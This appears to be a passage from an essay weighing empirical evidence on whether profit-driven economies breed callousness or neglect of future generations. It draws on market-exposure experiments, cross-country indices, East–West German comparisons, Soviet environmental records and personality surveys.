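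Experiments that assign market exposure at random are rarer. Jha, Shayo and Weiss encouraged Israelis to hold or trade shares for up to seven weeks. This raised by about 6 percentage points, a quarter of the usual level, the proportion who said that most people can be trusted. Chen and Reinhart, in *Markets and morality*, paid 180 online workers either for their own results or according to a contest with other workers. Of those paid for their own results, 51 percent gave part of their pay to charity, compared with 41 percent of those in the contest. Among the contestants, 54 percent of the winners gave and 32 percent of the losers. The effects on moral judgement also differed between rich and poor countries, but a sample of 180 is small for such comparisons.

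Nearly all these studies are limited as tests of the critics' claim because exposure to markets is not the same as living in a profit-driven economy. An Arsi herder owns his cattle and works for himself whether he lives one hour from the market or five. A Soviet steelworker who bought all his food in state shops would have counted as fully integrated into the market on Henrich's measure. The studies weaken the idea that trade makes people callous, but they do not establish what happens when private owners control most production.

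### Poverty, inequality and provision for the future

Law, Syropoulos and colleagues studied provision for the future directly in *Why Poverty in the Present Matters for Intergenerational Concern*, a paper accepted for publication in 2026. They used data on 144 countries and two measures. Long-term orientation is a cultural score based on surveys, and is higher where values and education prepare people for the future. Jamie McQuilkin's Intergenerational Solidarity Index rates what countries do for later generations on a scale from 1 to 100.

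The index combines nine indicators in three groups: environmental, social and economic. It averages the indicators within each group, then multiplies the three averages and takes the cube root, so that a country cannot easily make up for a very low score in one group. For example, scores of 90, 90 and 10 give 43, although their ordinary average is 63. The index then lowers the scores of countries that produce a lot of oil, gas or coal per person, by more than a third in the worst cases.

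Poorer and more unequal countries scored lower on both solidarity and long-term orientation. Inequality was measured by the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 100 if one person has it all. A country ten points higher on the Gini index scored about 8 points lower on solidarity, or 6 points lower once Law and colleagues controlled for democracy, national income and population. As they point out, the Gini index is one of the nine indicators in the solidarity measure, so some correlation was inevitable. The measure of long-term orientation does not include the Gini index, so this overlap cannot explain that result.

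Democracy seemed to matter at least as much as inequality. Inequality alone accounted for 12 percent of the differences in solidarity between countries, and adding the three other factors raised this to 45 percent. Each extra point on a ten-point democracy scale was associated with 4.6 more points of solidarity. Part of this association reflects wealth and education, because the figure fell to 1.9 when Law and colleagues replaced inequality with human development.

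None of these figures measures how capitalist an economy is. Incomes are fairly equal in both Sweden and Belarus, even though private owners run most of Sweden's economy and the state runs much of Belarus's. If profit-driven economies harm the future by causing inequality, as a critic could argue, then a market economy that taxes and redistributes more should largely avoid that harm.

Law and colleagues also analysed surveys of 123,502 people in 34 European countries and regions from 2009 to 2011. People rated from 1 to 4 how far they agreed that "we need to reform" for the sake of later generations, even if that meant some sacrifice today, and placed themselves on a ten-step scale from the bottom of society to the top. Agreement was 0.047 points higher with each step up, so people on the top step averaged about 0.4 points more than those on the bottom. The difference was smaller in more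 unequal countries.

The critics would expect people near the top to care less, so this counts slightly against them. But people can say that "we" should make sacrifices without making any themselves, so Law and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,264 Americans. They gave each person $5, $10 or $20 to keep or donate to organisations that protect future generations, and carried out the choices of ten people. People with $20 gave more dollars than people with $5, but the same proportion. Those who felt they were higher up in society gave a larger proportion, by about 2 percentage points for each step up.

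A small windfall evidently does not have the effect that years of security may have. Long hardship can make people focus on urgent needs, and it may also affect how they treat the living. Holland, Silva and Mace (2012), in *Lost Letter Measure of Variation in Altruistic Behaviour in 20 Neighbourhoods*, dropped stamped letters on London streets and found that the odds of someone posting one were 91 percent lower in the poorest areas than in the richest. For example, if people posted nine letters in ten in a rich area, they would post fewer than half in a poor one. Any comparison of economic systems has to allow for differences in wealth, because market economies have usually been richer than their rivals.

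The European surveys also indicate that a country's economic system could explain at most a small part of the differences in people's concern for later generations. Only 7 percent of the variation in their answers was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country, even though the sample included countries that had been communist until about 1990.

### Measures of capitalism itself

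Some researchers do use measures of how market-driven a country is. The Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank in Canada, scores countries on five things: the size of government, legal protection of property, stable money, freedom to trade abroad and light regulation. Berggren and Jordahl (2006) found in *Free to Trust* that people trust one another more in countries with higher scores, and that the legal system and property rights mattered most. This supports markets with reliable courts much more clearly than it supports small governments. Denmark scores high overall despite its high taxes.

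Shalom Schwartz's *Cultural and Individual Value Correlates of Capitalism* (2007) compared 20 rich capitalist countries by how far their firms rely on competition instead of long-term cooperation with unions, banks and one another. It found that the cultures of the more competitive economies, such as the United States, put more weight on ambition and hierarchy and less on equality and harmony with nature. Tim Kasser's *Cultural Values and the Well-Being of Future Generations* (2011) found that rich countries that put more weight on equality and harmony with nature treated children better and emitted less carbon dioxide.

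These two studies are among the critics' best evidence, but that evidence is weak. In a sample of 20 countries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and countries such as Sweden and Norway have much more in common than their style of capitalism. The values may also have come before the economic system, since people who care about equality can vote for strong unions. At most, the studies suggest that one kind of profit-driven economy is better for later generations than another.

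### What planned economies left behind

In the late 1980s East Germany released about 5 million tonnes a year of sulphur dioxide, a gas that damages lungs and forests. West Germany, with almost four times as many people, released about 1 million. East Germany therefore released nearly twenty times as much per person, although the two had been one country until the 1940s.

Poverty explains part of this, because East Germany had little foreign currency for imported oil and burned its own sulphur-rich brown coal instead. Dictatorship also played a part, since the government made environmental data a state secret in 1982 and the police harassed people who collected their own. West Germany's emissions had also been about three times higher at the start of the decade. As the constraint account would predict, they fell because a 1983 regulation forced power stations to clean their smoke, not because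 power companies had become more caring. The regulation came when voters were alarmed about dying forests and had just elected the first Greens to parliament.

Sulphur dioxide mostly harms people alive at the time, but East Germany also left longer-lasting pollution. Wismut, a company owned jointly by the Soviet and East German states, mined uranium for Soviet weapons and reactors and left behind ponds of radioactive sludge. The cleanup has cost German taxpayers roughly 7 billion euros since reunification. The American record with uranium is not much better. Private companies there also mined mainly for their government's weapons programme, and they left more than 500 abandoned mines on Navajo land.

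Soviet planners took water from the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to grow cotton, and most of the sea, once the world's fourth-largest lake, dried up. Soviet whaling is an even clearer case of neglecting the future without pursuing profit. The biologists Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham estimate that Soviet ships killed about 534,000 whales in the twentieth century and hid about 179,000 of them from the international body that set the limits. The fleets had to meet yearly targets set by weight, although the country had little use for much of the meat. Crews earned bonuses for exceeding the targets, and the next plan then set higher targets.

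The journalist Charles Homans (2013) reports in *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century* that scientists warned the Soviet fisheries minister, Alexander Ishkov, that their grandchildren would live in a world without whales. Ishkov replied that their grandchildren were not the ones who could remove him from his job. A chief executive could say the same about people who will drink from a polluted river in sixty years. Marx attributed the "external coercive laws" acting on capitalists to competition, but yearly targets in a planned economy can put much the same pressure on a manager.

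Central planners sometimes protected natural resources for the future. The historian Stephen Brain argues in *Stalin's Environmentalism* (2010) that in the 1940s the Soviet Union protected more forest from logging than any country ever had, largely to keep its rivers flowing. A dictator can protect a forest without the consent of voters or owners, but a successor can end that protection in the same way.

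The comparison looks different for climate change, probably the longest-lasting of these harms. In the late 1980s, annual carbon dioxide emissions were about 20 tonnes per person in the United States and 13 or 14 in the Soviet Union. The Soviet economy emitted more for each dollar of output, but it produced much less for people to consume. East Germany was poorer than West Germany and also emitted more per person, about 20 tonnes against 12. Planned economies therefore used resources more wastefully, but the richest market economy harmed the climate more because it was so large. Anyone who credits markets with growth also has to count the resulting emissions against them.

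### East and West Germans

Researchers have also used the division of Germany to study character. For *Types and Patterns* (1999), Axel Ockenfels and Joachim Weimann had eastern and western students play games soon after reunification. In one game, three players each had a two-thirds chance of winning money and decided beforehand how much they would give any losers if they won. Easterners promised less. About twenty years after the Wall fell, a team that included both researchers repeated the game with students who had hardly known socialism, and again found less solidarity in the east (*Still Different After All These Years*, 2011).

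Dan Ariely, Lars Hornuf and colleagues asked 259 people in Berlin's citizen offices to roll a die and report results that decided their pay. They found that people with East German backgrounds cheated more than people with West German ones, and that those who had lived longer under socialism cheated more (*The Impact of Two Different Economic Systems on Dishonesty*, 2019). *Time Preferences and Political Regimes* (Tim Friehe and Markus Pannenberg, 2020) found that former East and West Germans were about equally patient overall, and that former East Germans were less prone to prefer a reward just because it was immediate.

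This evidence cannot separate the effects of the secret police from those of the lack of private profit, even though it appears to favour markets on honesty and solidarity. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch found that people trusted others less in East German counties where the Stasi had more informers (*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, 2021). All these counties had the same planned economy, so surveillance probably caused some of the damage by itself. Students in the second solidarity game had also grown up with high unemployment and seen many neighbours leave, both results of the transition to capitalism.

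Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann (2020) show in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* that the regions that became East and West Germany already differed before the war, for instance in how many people were working class and how many went to church. About a fifth of East Germans left for the west before the Wall went up in 1961. If more trusting or enterprising people were more likely to leave, this selective migration could have produced some of the differences that researchers attribute to socialism.

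### Callousness and empathy by country

In *Aversive Societal Conditions Explain Differences in "Dark" Personality*, Ingo Zettler, Lau Lilleholt and colleagues (2025) used a much larger sample, about 1.8 million people in 183 countries. Participants filled in an online questionnaire measuring the "dark factor", a willingness to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense and to find justifications for it. The trait is close to what critics of capitalism mean by callousness. They report that people scored higher in countries that had more corruption, inequality, poverty and violence about two decades earlier, and that the same pattern held among the American states.

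The researchers suggest that people who grow up where rule-breakers prosper learn to behave that way themselves, which would be formation. Private ownership is not one of the four conditions, and Denmark and New Zealand, which had low scores, are market economies with little corruption. Inequality is one of the four and does count against some forms of capitalism, but the researchers combined it with the other three, so their main result does not show how much it matters alone. People also chose to take the test, and those who took it in poor countries may be less typical of their populations than those in rich countries.

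Empathy follows no obvious economic pattern. *Differences in Empathic Concern and Perspective Taking Across 63 Countries* (Chopik, O'Brien and Konrath, 2017) analysed an online survey of about 104,000 people. Ecuador ranked highest in empathy and the United States seventh. Seven of the ten lowest countries were in Eastern Europe, where communist governments had ruled until around 1990. The survey does not establish that communism was the cause, because some countries had few participants and people may interpret the questions differently in different languages. The high ranking of the United States, which many people regard as the purest example of capitalism, also makes it rash to claim that capitalism destroys empathy.

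### Citizens and the people who rule them

The critics' claim is about who gains power, and a country's average callousness is weak evidence of that. Suppose that people in country A are on average 0.26 standard deviations less callous than people in country B, which is about how far a typical European country stood from the average in the survey on sacrifices for the future. Suppose also that callousness has a correlation of 0.2 with career success in country A and none in country B. The most successful 1 percent in country A would then be about 0.27 standard deviations more callous than the most successful 1 percent in country B.

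East Germans may have cheated more in Berlin's citizen offices because they had lived with shortages and informers, even if the men who ran East German industry were no worse than the heads of Western companies. Psychologists could have given both groups of leaders the same test in 1990, but I know of no study that did.

Research on Chinese officials suggests that promotion outside private business can reward similar conduct. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou (2005) found that provincial leaders were more likely to win promotion when their provinces grew quickly. In *Pollution for Promotion*, Ruixue Jia found that pollution rose when governors gained connections that improved their chances of promotion. Shareholders did not choose these officials, though their provinces had many private firms by then. Like chief executives with shares about to vest, the officials were responding to what would soon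 benefit them, so this too is better evidence of constraint than of selection for callous people.

*The First Shall Be Last?* (Ákos Róna-Tas, 1994) found that former Communist officials in Hungary had an advantage in setting up companies after communism fell. This fits Luke Kemp's view that all hierarchies favour similar characters, but it also fits the simpler explanation that officials had useful contacts and knew which state property was worth buying.

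Profit-driven economies have not treated later generations clearly worse than the planned economies that have existed, and they did better on most kinds of pollution. Much of their advantage seems to come from wealth, elections and a free press, which let living people object. The mixed record of state-owned firms also suggests that replacing private owners is not enough to protect later generations. The fifth link, which concerns selection, remains almost untested, so markets may still promote callous people more than other systems do. There is better evidence that some market economies provide for the future much less well than others.
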